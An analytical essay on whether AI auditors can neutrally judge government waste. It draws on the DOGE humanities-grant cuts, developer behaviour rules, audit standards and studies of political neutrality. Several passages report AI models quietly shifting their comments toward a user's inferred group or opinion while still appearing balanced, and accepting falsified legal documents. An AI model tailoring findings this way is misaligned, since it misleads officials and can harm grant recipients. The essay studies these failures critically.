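| Model | Gap with group only | Gap with opinion only |
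|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Among the 13 models, those whose answers shifted most with the group tended to shift least with the opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A test that only stated opinions would therefore have missed Kimi-K2.5's tendency to guess from the group. When the prompt contained both cues, the shift was usually about equal to the larger of the two separate shifts, not their sum.

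Some models responded more to the user's group than to the user's own words. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved about 7 points to the right. An AI auditor that behaved this way might give a conservative official who wants to protect school meals a list of reasons to cut them, rather than deferring to the official's view.

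The guesses were also harder to notice. The judging models checked whether each comment left out one side's facts, and found that 9% did with no cue, 20% with the group only, 28% with the opinion only and 39% with both. So most comments in the group-only condition still looked balanced, although their overall position had shifted. A requester who dislikes diversity grants and receives a list of them has little reason to ask how the model chose them.

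Fu and colleagues also tested five models after giving them political personas of their own. The personas changed the models' starting positions but barely affected how far the user's cues could move them. Telling an AI auditor that it is a neutral inspector may therefore do little to stop a user's cues from swaying it, though the researchers tried only left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas.

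The experiment is a limited guide to auditing. The models commented on news rather than searching grant files, and the researchers set the models' reasoning effort as low as possible. None of the 13 models was among the strongest available by late 2026. Two of the three judges were also models under test. In a check on 100 answers to prompts with both cues, the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63). The judges also agreed with one another less on those answers, so the 7-point shifts are uncertain.

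The prompt's wording may also explain some of the shift. It described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which a model could reasonably interpret as an invitation to tailor its comment. This objection applies less to the opinion condition, because the users stated their views but never asked the model to adopt them. Swapping the requester's politics on a real grant file would be a more direct test.

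### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec (last revised on 29 October 2026), make the same distinction between a stated preference and a guessed one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively by default. Users, and developers who build on the models, can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

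The rule depends on a ranking of instructions. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Below these came guidelines, which hints can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed objectivity among the user-level defaults of an earlier edition. He wrote in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking remains fundamentally the same in the new one. A job at a conservative think tank is a hint, so it should not be enough to switch objectivity off.

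The request to "list the wasteful grants in this file" names no perspective, so the default applies. It also presupposes that some of the grants are wasteful. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. To best fit these rules, the model would report any duplicate payments or missing deliveries, explain that the rest depends on what the requester means by waste, and ask for that definition. If the requester replies, "I mean any grant for diversity training," the definition is explicit, and the model can list those grants.

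The rules also give the model a reason to consider the requester's views. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions. A new part of the Spec tells them to use past conversations and memories to do so. Last week's complaint about diversity grants is that kind of context. The two rules are compatible if a model uses the complaint to decide what to ask about but not what counts as waste. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new edition is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about such cases.

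An agency that builds its own tool can define waste in the developer's instructions, which outrank anything an inspector types. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of these instructions, so an inspector could receive a list of "wasteful" grants without seeing the definition used to select them. By contrast, under the 2025 edition, a definition in an uploaded document, such as a think tank's report, has no authority unless somebody with authority tells the model to use it.

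Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave in a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions. Operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, can adjust this default. Claude should treat their instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, but give them less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instructions could be.

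Claude's first answer to the same request should therefore be much like that of OpenAI's models. Claude should report what the file proves and ask what the requester means by waste. An operator that runs a campaign's research tool could have Claude list diversity grants without arguing the other side. If an operator wanted the same list to stop payments, Claude should ask more questions, because a mistake could hurt more people.

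Neither document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adherence to Anthropic's constitution averaged 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and scored below that average on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, so these figures don't show how their successors behave, but an agency would be unwise to assume that a model follows its developer's published rules without testing it.

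### A campaign's research and an agency's decision

Suppose a campaign group asks an AI auditor for every grant in the file that funds diversity training and explains that it will call them wasteful in a report. The auditor should do this thoroughly, quoting the matching line in each grant, marking doubtful matches, and giving the total as money for diversity training. If it finds a law that requires the training, it should mention that too, since the group's opponents will. The group then makes its argument under its own name, readers can disagree, and nobody's payments stop. A peace group asking about fighter aircraft should get the same help.

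Suppose an agency official makes the same request in order to end the grants. The AI auditor can still find the ones that fund diversity training. But to recommend ending them, it needs a law, regulation or grant condition that allows the agency to end a grant for that reason. It also needs better evidence than a short description, and the grant holder needs a chance to reply before the money stops. If the official is instead choosing among new applications and has lawful discretion over priorities, using the same list may be proper.

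OpenAI's rules partly support this difference. Its models should consider the circumstances of people affected by their work and follow professional norms, Newsroom America reports. For an auditor, those norms include having a criterion. Models acting on a user's behalf should also stay within an agreed scope, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Ending a grant can be irreversible in practice if the recipient has to lay off its staff. But in the latest edition OpenAI demoted its rule on side effects to a user-level default, as Mowshowitz points out, so an official could explicitly override it. The agency therefore needs its own procedures to protect grant holders.

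When the AI auditor tells an official that the file contains no legal ground for ending these grants, the decision stays with the official, who can supply the ground, ask a lawyer or go ahead without the auditor's endorsement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's general position similarly, saying the model should warn people who seem to be making a mistake but not substitute its judgement for theirs. An official might object that the auditor is second-guessing an elected government, which would be true if it had hidden the list or quietly left grants off it.

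The AI auditor often can't tell which of the two requests it has received. An aide can describe a termination list as research, and an agency can act on a campaign's list months later. This is another reason to label grants by what they fund. The label "funds diversity training" is accurate in both a campaign report and an agency's files. If a grant is labeled "wasteful" instead, the agency may stop a payment on the basis of one group's opinion.

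## Can the law behind a programme supply the definition?

A legislature has usually voted on what a programme is for. An AI auditor could use that statutory purpose as its test and call spending wasteful only if it fails to serve it. The definition of waste would then not depend on who requested the audit. Before judging a grant, the auditor would read the statute that created the programme, the appropriation (the law that provides the money, sometimes with conditions) and the award terms, which record what the recipient agreed to do.

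This rule can disappoint requesters on either side of politics. McMahon, the judge in the humanities case, cites the law on federal family-planning grants, which bars funding for programmes "where abortion is a method of family planning". The auditor would flag a clinic that spent its grant on abortions, even if the requester considers abortion ordinary health care. It would not flag a history of a Native American tribe just because the requester dislikes diversity programmes.

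### Two tests for the same grant

The statute behind the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) lists ten purposes for its grants. The fourth covers work that reflects the variety of "our American cultural heritage" and mentions the cultures of minority, inner-city, rural and tribal communities. The same section requires the NEH's chair to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

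Justin Fox of DOGE called his search terms "Detection Codes". The table pairs some of them with the closest parts of the statute.

| What Congress told the NEH to support | Fox's search terms |
|---|---|
| Work reflecting the diversity of American heritage | "diversity", "melting pot" |
| The culture of tribal communities | "tribal", "Indigenous", "Native" |
| The culture of minority communities | "minorities", "BIPOC", "immigrants" |
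| Scholars and institutions traditionally underrepresented | "marginalized", "inclusion", "equity" |

When Fox looked for grants to cut, he often searched for the work that Congress had asked the NEH to fund. McMahon found no indication that Fox or his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had read the statute.

One of the grants was for digitising mid-twentieth-century African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It failed DOGE's test because ChatGPT labelled it DEI for preserving "underrepresented voices". Under the statute, this counts in the project's favour because the newspapers belong to the culture of a minority community. Digitising them also serves the tenth purpose, to preserve research materials and give people access to them.

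A grant can also pass DOGE's test and fail the statutory one. Suppose the NEH had paid for a study of how to weld steel bridges. The description would contain none of Fox's terms, and ChatGPT would probably have answered no, but the statute doesn't let the NEH fund engineering.

A grant that passes the statutory test can still lead to an audit finding if the recipient doesn't meet the award terms. Suppose a library received $200,000 to digitise 80,000 pages of newspapers and stopped after 60,000. The missing quarter is worth $50,000, and the auditor can use the award terms as the criterion for a finding. Before 2025, NEH officials seem to have ended grants only for failures of this kind. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, and those he remembered involved recipients who had not kept to the terms.

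Reading the award terms also helps an auditor see what a cancellation might cost. William Goldstein had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer when DOGE cancelled the award. The government would avoid paying the last $10,000, but if Goldstein couldn't afford to finish the book without it, the $50,000 already paid would have produced no book.

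An auditor that looks for "the law" may find conflicting documents. President Trump's order against DEI programmes classed them as wasteful, while the NEH's governing statute directs it to support minority cultures. The statute ranks higher. McMahon explains that a president can use an order to direct how officials exercise their existing powers, but not to create new ones.

### What the statute leaves open

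The ten purposes are so broad that they exclude very little. One is to "foster the interchange of information in the humanities", which covers almost any conference, book or website about history. The Boston Pops recordings and the whale skeleton would probably pass the statutory test, but so would a scholarly edition that cost three times as much as it should have. The test would have prevented many of the absurd flags at the NEH, but an auditor using it alone would find hardly any waste.

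The purposes can also conflict. Suppose the NEH has $60,000 left, enough for either an edition of a Latin text or a series of talks in small-town libraries. The edition would serve the eighth purpose, to support scholarly publishing, and the talks would serve the ninth, to reach people who would otherwise miss out for geographic or economic reasons. Congress did not rank the two, so an auditor that called either choice wasteful would have to weight them itself, as it would the urban and rural jobs in the two training schemes.

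Officials may choose between lawful purposes. McMahon accepted that a new administration can prefer some kinds of scholarship when it awards future grants, within the limits of the statute and the Constitution. One chair might want more work on the American founding and another more on immigration, and neither preference is wasteful if statutory purpose is the only criterion.

Ending an existing grant is harder to justify. US rules let a federal agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", but only "to the extent authorized by law" and in line with the award's terms. DOGE's termination letters borrowed the wording about priorities, but McMahon held that officials cannot define an agency's priorities in a way that contradicts the statute, and that the rule gave DOGE no power to end NEH grants. An AI auditor that quoted only the phrase about priorities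 would have seriously misled its requester.

The letters also cited a presidential order to eliminate everything at the NEH that the statute did not require. The order also takes the law as its criterion, but with the opposite result. Congress authorised the chair to make grants for ten purposes and did not require any particular grant. Almost every NEH grant would therefore count as waste if the law had to require it, but almost none would if the law only had to authorise it. A requester who tells an auditor to "follow the statute" still has to choose between these two standards.

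Judges can also disagree about what a sentence in a statute means. Textualists ask what the words would have meant to an ordinary reader, and purposivists ask what the legislature was trying to achieve. ChatGPT's DEI list included a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The fourth purpose refers to "our American cultural heritage", so a textualist would probably say it does not cover a study of a minority in China. A purposivist could point to another part of the Act, where Congress praised "mutual respect for the diverse beliefs and values of all persons and groups". The study would qualify anyway, because the NEH may support research in the humanities generally. But if the fourth purpose were the only one in the Act, the outcome could depend on which method the judge used.

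A lawful rule can also be a bad one, like the all-or-nothing rule that the Dutch courts accepted for years. Legislatures can order waste. Suppose a legislature makes an army buy forty vehicles that its generals don't want, because the factory is in a powerful member's district. The purchase does what the statute requires, so an auditor limited to statutory purpose could not call it waste. The auditor could still report that the army has no use for the vehicles, and the legislature could reconsider.

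### Can the president decline to spend the money?

An AI auditor can learn what Congress wanted to fund from a statute and an appropriation. Whether the president has to spend the money is a separate dispute. Declining to spend it is called impoundment. President Nixon impounded funds on a large scale in the early 1970s, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may hold the money back for up to 45 days of its session while it decides. If Congress has not agreed by then, the agency must release the money. The president may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as to prepare for contingencies or to keep the savings from greater efficiency, but not because of a disagreement with the programme. This is close to the distinction between means and ends. If an agency can buy $10 million worth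 of vaccines for $8 million, it may hold back the other $2 million for a time, but a president who thinks the government shouldn't buy vaccines can cancel the funding only if Congress agrees.

The Trump administration holds that the Act is unconstitutional. The administration's supporters argue that an appropriation is a ceiling, not an order to spend everything, and that a president responsible for running the government must be able to stop unnecessary spending. They also point out that presidents declined to spend money long before 1974. In 1803, for example, Thomas Jefferson left $50,000 for gunboats unspent.

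Opponents reply that the Constitution gives Congress control of spending and requires the president to carry out its laws faithfully. They argue that a president who could refuse to spend could end any programme without Congress voting to repeal it. They add that Congress had allowed Jefferson to buy up to fifteen gunboats but had not ordered him to buy any. Their reply seems stronger where Congress has clearly required the spending than where it has only permitted it.

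Timing can decide these disputes before a court does. In late August 2025, the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Much of the money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were over, so withholding it until then would cancel it even if Congress did nothing. GAO considers this tactic illegal. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion for the time being, because the aid groups that had sued probably could not use that kind of lawsuit to enforce the appropriation. It did not decide whether the Act is constitutional.

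Courts have also heard many cases about frozen and cancelled grants, with mixed results. In August 2026, an appeals court upheld an order that stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from cancelling $20 billion in climate grants. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants*, noted that the win might be short-lived because the case could quickly go to the Supreme Court. Later that week, an appeals court ruled against a mass freeze on grants from two Biden-era spending laws but held that agencies can't be forced to pay the grants out, according to Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*. The federal appeals court in Washington lifted a block on a much wider pause in grants and loans because it considered the lawsuit moot after the White House budget office withdrew the memo ordering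 the pause, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

Part of the disagreement is about jurisdiction. Grant holders who want to enforce a contractual right to payment have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to order an agency to reinstate a grant. McMahon kept jurisdiction over the humanities case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, but her order did not require the NEH to pay anyone immediately.

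An AI auditor can establish how much Congress appropriated, how much an agency is withholding, what reason the agency gave and whether the president has sent Congress a request, but it can't settle the constitutional dispute. It takes a side if it records the withheld money as "waste avoided", or as "illegally withheld" before a court has ruled.

### Can models interpret the law?

Any competent model can match a tribal history project to the words "tribal community", but researchers have mostly tested harder questions, with less reassuring results.

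*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 questions drawn from US appeals in which one judge dissented. Each question gave the facts and both sides' best arguments, with the names changed. Each model answered every question 20 times, using the settings that should make its answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

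A legal expert compared pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next, just as the judges in these cases had differed with each other. Inconsistency on such close questions is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but it is a problem for an official who asks only once. If a model answers in 14 of 20 runs that an agency may end a grant, a single run has about a 30% chance of giving the opposite answer, and the official may have no way to tell that the question was close.

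*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 scenarios about insurance claims to test whether models understand legal wording as ordinary people do, which matters most to textualists. In one, a policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water, and a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint. GPT-4 leaned strongly toward saying the policy covered the damage, but only 17% of the people asked agreed.

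The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "is John covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgment under every wording. The researchers used mostly small models, they judged each answer by its first word, and some of the wordings would confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers agreed in only a third of cases. Purushothama and colleagues warn that people with a stake in the outcome could go "prompt shopping", rewording a question until they get the answer they want. An official who wants to cut a grant could do the same with a question about its statutory purpose.

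*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to misleading legal text. The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its scope. The models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents in which the researchers had altered details such as dates, exceptions or which rule takes priority. The prompt allowed the models to disregard a document that seemed misleading.

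| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so the two stronger models did worse than chance when given altered documents. Llama, a much smaller model, was harder to mislead but made less use of the correct documents. The test is severe, since a lawyer who had only the altered documents might be fooled too. It still suggests that an AI auditor should get the statute from an official source rather than rely on a requester's summary. If an aide uploads a memo claiming that Congress has banned the NEH from funding minority history, a model that would have answered correctly without the memo may accept the claim.

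None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models would probably do better, especially on awkwardly worded questions. It is less clear that they would be better at rejecting false authority, because the models that made the best use of correct documents in this experiment were also among the easiest to mislead.

### Legal alignment

Some researchers want AI systems to take more of their standards from the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers now steer models mainly through company-written rules and users' preferences, with too little public input. In a democracy, laws ideally come from a public process whose authority people recognise, which is also the best argument for taking the definition of waste from a statute rather than from a requester or an AI company.

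Kolt and colleagues propose using the law in three ways. The first is to have AI systems follow the legal rules a person would have to follow, so that a system marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to software. The second is to use lawyers' methods of interpretation when a system's instructions don't clearly cover a situation. The third is to use legal concepts as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy.

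One difficulty is deciding which law applies. A federal grant to a tribal college in Arizona could involve federal, state and tribal law. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the choice could depend on where the AI system operates, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. A requester who is allowed to decide can pick the law that gives the answer they want.

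Kolt and colleagues also deliberately leave the method of interpretation open, listing textualism and purposivism among the options. Somebody has to choose a method before an auditor can judge the Uyghur study under the fourth purpose, and if the developer chooses, an AI company is again influencing which grants count as waste. Kolt and colleagues also doubt that current systems can do the moral reasoning that some purposivist methods require.

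The argument also depends on the legitimacy of the institutions that made the law. It is much weaker in a country whose rulers appoint the legislature, and an AI auditor used around the world would need some way to tell which institutions are legitimate. Even in a democracy, a statute may be decades old, and voters today might not support it.

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other approaches should supplement. For an AI auditor, treating the law as a lower bound is easier to defend than making it the whole definition of waste. An auditor that does this won't call a grant purposeless when Congress voted for its purpose, or recommend a termination that the official has no power to order. It would still have to compare prices to find out whether the library paid too much to scan its newspapers.

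## Are there politically neutral criteria for waste?

An auditor can compare what two libraries paid to scan a newspaper page without deciding whether libraries should scan newspapers. National audit offices rely heavily on comparisons like this, and in some countries the law stops them from going further. In the UK, the Comptroller and Auditor General heads the National Audit Office (NAO) and reports to Parliament. Part II of the National Audit Act 1983, *Economy, Efficiency and Effectiveness Examinations*, lets the Comptroller examine how well a government department has used its resources. But under section 6(2), the Comptroller is not entitled "to question the merits of the policy objectives" of the department. Similar limits apply to examinations of local authorities and other bodies funded mainly by public money.

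Under a rule like this, an auditor could count the air monitors, compare their price and check whether anybody used the readings, but could not endorse the council member's view that schools shouldn't monitor air at all.

Many other countries set a similar limit. INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, notes in *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019) that many of its members are not allowed to review the policy behind a programme. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026) states, without exceptions, that performance auditors do not question the legislature's intentions and decisions, and examine only whether poor implementation kept a programme from meeting its objectives.

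INTOSAI still lets auditors examine whether officials had adequate information when they chose a policy. Auditors who start from a severe and verified problem may even propose a change in the law. An auditor could therefore suggest amending the statute behind the army's forty unwanted vehicles without taking a view on how large the army should be.

### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

Auditors call their three main tests the three Es. Economy means keeping down the cost of what a programme buys while still getting the right quality at the right time. Efficiency compares what a programme buys with what it produces. Effectiveness means how well the programme met its objectives.

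Economy is the easiest criterion to judge without taking sides, although the lowest price is not always the most economical. Suppose one air monitor costs $3,000 and lasts five years, while another costs $1,000 and lasts one year. The first costs $600 per year of use and the second costs $1,000. People who want to abolish air monitoring and people who want more of it can both accept that calculation.

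Judging efficiency always requires a comparison. If a technician in one district checks 12 monitors a day and a technician in another checks eight at the same wage, the second district pays 50% more per check. The extra cost may be waste, or it may be because the second district's schools are further apart. More evidence can settle the question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

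To judge effectiveness, the auditor needs an objective set by the people who approved the programme. Suppose the council wanted to reduce the time that classroom air exceeds a pollution limit. In schools with monitors, that time falls from 100 hours a year to 70. In similar schools without monitors, it falls from 100 to 80. The monitors then probably account for about 10 of the 30 hours, since the air was improving anyway. INTOSAI counts comparisons with a control group among the most sophisticated methods, but warns that they are not always feasible.

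An auditor can report those 10 hours without taking a side. The three Es do not show whether 10 hours of cleaner air are worth $600,000, so the council has to decide that.

INTOSAI also wants criteria to be free from bias and to lead another auditor, in the same circumstances, to reasonably consistent conclusions. Auditors must discuss their criteria with the body they are auditing. The criterion "the county received the monitors it paid for" would pass the consistency test, but "related to DEI" would have failed it, since Fox and McDonald disagreed about the Holocaust education programme.

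Some audit offices add equity as a fourth E, which covers questions such as who can get a service and whether it narrows the gap between regions. Equity is harder to apply neutrally because legislatures set it as a goal for some programmes, such as those meant to create jobs in rural counties, but not for others. An auditor who always or never considers it may therefore judge some programmes against the wrong goals. INTOSAI allows auditors to treat equity as part of effectiveness where it is an explicit aim, which is probably the safest course for an AI auditor too.

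### Where does policy end and delivery begin?

The auditors' approach works only if they can separate a policy from the way officials carry it out. Brown (2007), in *Value for Money Accountability in the UK Government*, argues that this separation leaves some waste that nobody has to answer for. The NAO may not criticise policy. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials about the NAO's reports, chooses not to, because the government could easily ignore a committee split along party lines. Other committees criticise policy, but they lack the NAO's expertise and access to government records.

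Brown's example is the Private Finance Initiative, under which private companies financed public projects and the government paid them back over time. The government used it to buy computer systems but later ended that use. Brown argues that the policy was deeply flawed and created the conditions for waste, no matter how hard individual officials tried. He concedes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to isolate the specific causes of such waste.

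It is debatable whether the law protects a policy of this kind. Brown takes section 6(2) to forbid any criticism of government policy, but the wording he quotes covers only the merits of policy *objectives*. Private finance looks like a means of getting computers, so an auditor could arguably criticise it. But a government might use private finance because it wants companies to do more of the state's work, in which case private finance is itself an objective.

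The air monitors raise the same problem. If the county paid $160,000 more than its neighbour only because of a rule that the monitors must be American, a test of economy would flag that sum as waste. A council member who voted for the rule would call it the price of supporting American factories. Officials could abuse this argument by claiming, after a purchase, that any expensive habit was a policy objective. An AI auditor can check whether the rule existed before the purchase and report what it cost. If it did, whether to call the $160,000 waste depends on one's view of the rule.

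Brown suggests that this difficulty is one reason the NAO's value-for-money audits seemed to concentrate on economy. Measuring effectiveness is harder and can turn into criticism of policy. Parliament also judged the NAO mainly by how much money its recommendations saved. An AI auditor under similar pressure could check prices thoroughly while saying little about whether programmes work.

### How much should each person's dollar count?

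Even an auditor with perfect data has to add up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose a programme costs taxpayers $100 and leaves its recipients $80 better off. The other $20 is lost to administration and side effects, such as people working less. If a dollar counts the same whoever has it, the programme produces a net loss of $20.

Now suppose a dollar to a recipient counts as much as *w* dollars to a taxpayer. The gain is 80*w* and the cost is 100, so the programme creates value if *w* is more than 1.25. As with the rural and urban jobs, no record contains *w*.

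The US government has changed its mind about whether officials may use such weights. The White House budget office, OMB, sets out in Circular A-4 how agencies should compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The circular is not a guide to auditing grants, but the arithmetic is the same. Its 2023 revision, under President Biden, allowed agencies to give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people, on the ground that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. The weight depended on income:

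*w* = (median income / the group's income)^1.4

If taxpayers have the median income and recipients have half of it, *w* is 2 to the power of 1.4, or about 2.6. The recipients' $80 then counts as about $211, more than twice the cost. The programme breaks even if the recipients earn about 85% of the median.

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which has agencies describe who gains and who loses separately, without applying income weights to the total. The same programme could show a net benefit under one version and a net loss under the other, with no change in how it was run.

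Opponents of weights worry that agencies could use them to justify almost anything that helps poorer people, and say that governments can redistribute money more directly through taxes and benefits. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. The $80 counts as $160 with an exponent of 1 instead of 1.4, and as $320 with an exponent of 2. Supporters reply that counting every dollar equally is also a value judgement. How much people would pay for something depends partly on how much they have, so unweighted totals favour what richer people want.

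An AI auditor doesn't have to settle the argument about weights, which is unlikely to end soon. It can report that recipients gain $80 for every $100 spent, and that the programme is therefore worthwhile only to someone who values a recipient's dollar at least 1.25 times as much as a taxpayer's. Readers can use that result whatever value of *w* they prefer.

The discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, can matter just as much. The 2003 circular used rates of 3% and 7%, and the 2023 revision lowered the default to 2%. Suppose a flood wall costs $100 million and prevents $300 million of damage in 40 years. That benefit is worth about $136 million today at 2%, $92 million at 3% and $20 million at 7%, so the wall is a good investment only at 2% and a waste at the higher rates. Interest rates provide some evidence about which rate to use, but the choice also depends on how much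 people today owe to people in 40 years.

### Can an AI model be politically neutral?

Some researchers doubt that an AI model can be neutral about anything political. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Declining to take a position helps whichever side is already stronger. A model also learns from text and ratings that carry the biases of the people who produced them.

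They still think developers should try to get closer to neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do it. The last column of the table applies each one to a request to list the wasteful grants in a file.

| Approach | What it involves | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | No list |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts instead | Every grant and its cost, with no judgement |
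| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | What different critics would call wasteful, and why |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | One list, with a note on the view behind it |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users alike | The same list for a Republican and a Democrat |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own bias | A different list for each |
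| System transparency | Publishing the model's general biases | A list from a model with known leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different biases | Several models' lists for the requester to compare |

Each approach has a drawback. An auditor that refused to identify waste would leave out duplicate payments along with the political judgements. Avoidance can also introduce bias. Fisher and colleagues point out that when someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, replying that the current share is 30% may look like an endorsement of 30%. Reflective neutrality means guessing the requester's definition of waste, with the problems that causes.

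When an AI auditor flags a factual problem, such as missing monitors, uniform neutrality seems essential because the number missing can't depend on who asks. It isn't sufficient, though, because an auditor could give everyone the same slanted list. For disputes over what government should try to achieve, reasonable pluralism fits best, although someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

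The claim that neutrality is impossible is also less damaging to auditors than it sounds, because it applies most strongly to neutrality of effect. Almost any audit report will help one side. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge neutrality of justification, a narrower kind that requires only that the reasons for a conclusion don't assume one view of the good life is superior. An auditor who reports that thirty of the 200 monitors promised in the contract are missing arguably meets that standard, even if the report pleases the council member.

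Fisher and colleagues also tested how models handle political questions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to opinion questions. About 21% of answers from DeepSeek's R1 favored one side without disclosing it, as did about 8% from Meta's Llama 3.3. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers, and human checkers agreed with its classifications on only 75% of a small sample. The models are also old now. More importantly, the researchers asked openly for opinions. Listing wasteful grants also requires an opinion, but a request for such a list looks like a request for facts. A model that handles open opinion questions well may still treat this request as factual.

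### Approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality by how people react to an answer. They first rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From those that remain, they choose the one with the most equal approval from the two sides. An answer that both sides dislike equally therefore doesn't count as neutral if a better one is available.

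To test this, they chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion, gun control and taxing the wealthy. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight AI answers to each. Five models each gave their default answer, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of those argued for opposite sides, and the third was a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Then 7,434 people stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

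| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, it scored surprisingly close to an answer that took the reader's side, less than 10 points lower out of 100. Grok's default answers were almost as even, but both sides liked them less. The other four models' default answers did better with liberals.

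These results are encouraging for disputes over ends. If a requester asks whether diversity grants are a waste, an answer that presents both cases fairly will probably satisfy most people on each side, but some will object to any balance. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion fell by 26 points when the answers included the other side.

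However, approval is a poor test for factual flags. Suppose a report that thirty monitors are missing gets an approval score of 0.9 from the programme's opponents and 0.5 from its supporters, while a vaguer report that "some delivery records are incomplete" gets 0.7 from both. Neither report scores higher with both sides, so the definition would favour the vaguer one because its scores are equal. Stray and colleagues deliberately focused on disputes about values and left factual ones for later work. They expect the need to satisfy opponents to encourage accuracy, but have not tested this.

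Participants also gave lower approval to answers to emotionally or politically charged questions, and the request "list the wasteful grants" is itself charged. Some found it dehumanising when answers applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems. Some readers will therefore think an auditor who reports cost per result is taking a side, even if the auditor considers that measure neutral.

Stray and colleagues also divided people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual liberal-conservative split. The same may be true of crop subsidies, which have critics on both sides, so an answer that pleases Republicans and Democrats equally could still be unfair to farmers.

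### When models divide a budget themselves

An AI auditor that is given no criterion for waste may use its own sense of what governments should buy. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, such as health, pensions and housing. The prompt gave the total and a short description of the country's problems, and each model divided each budget six times.

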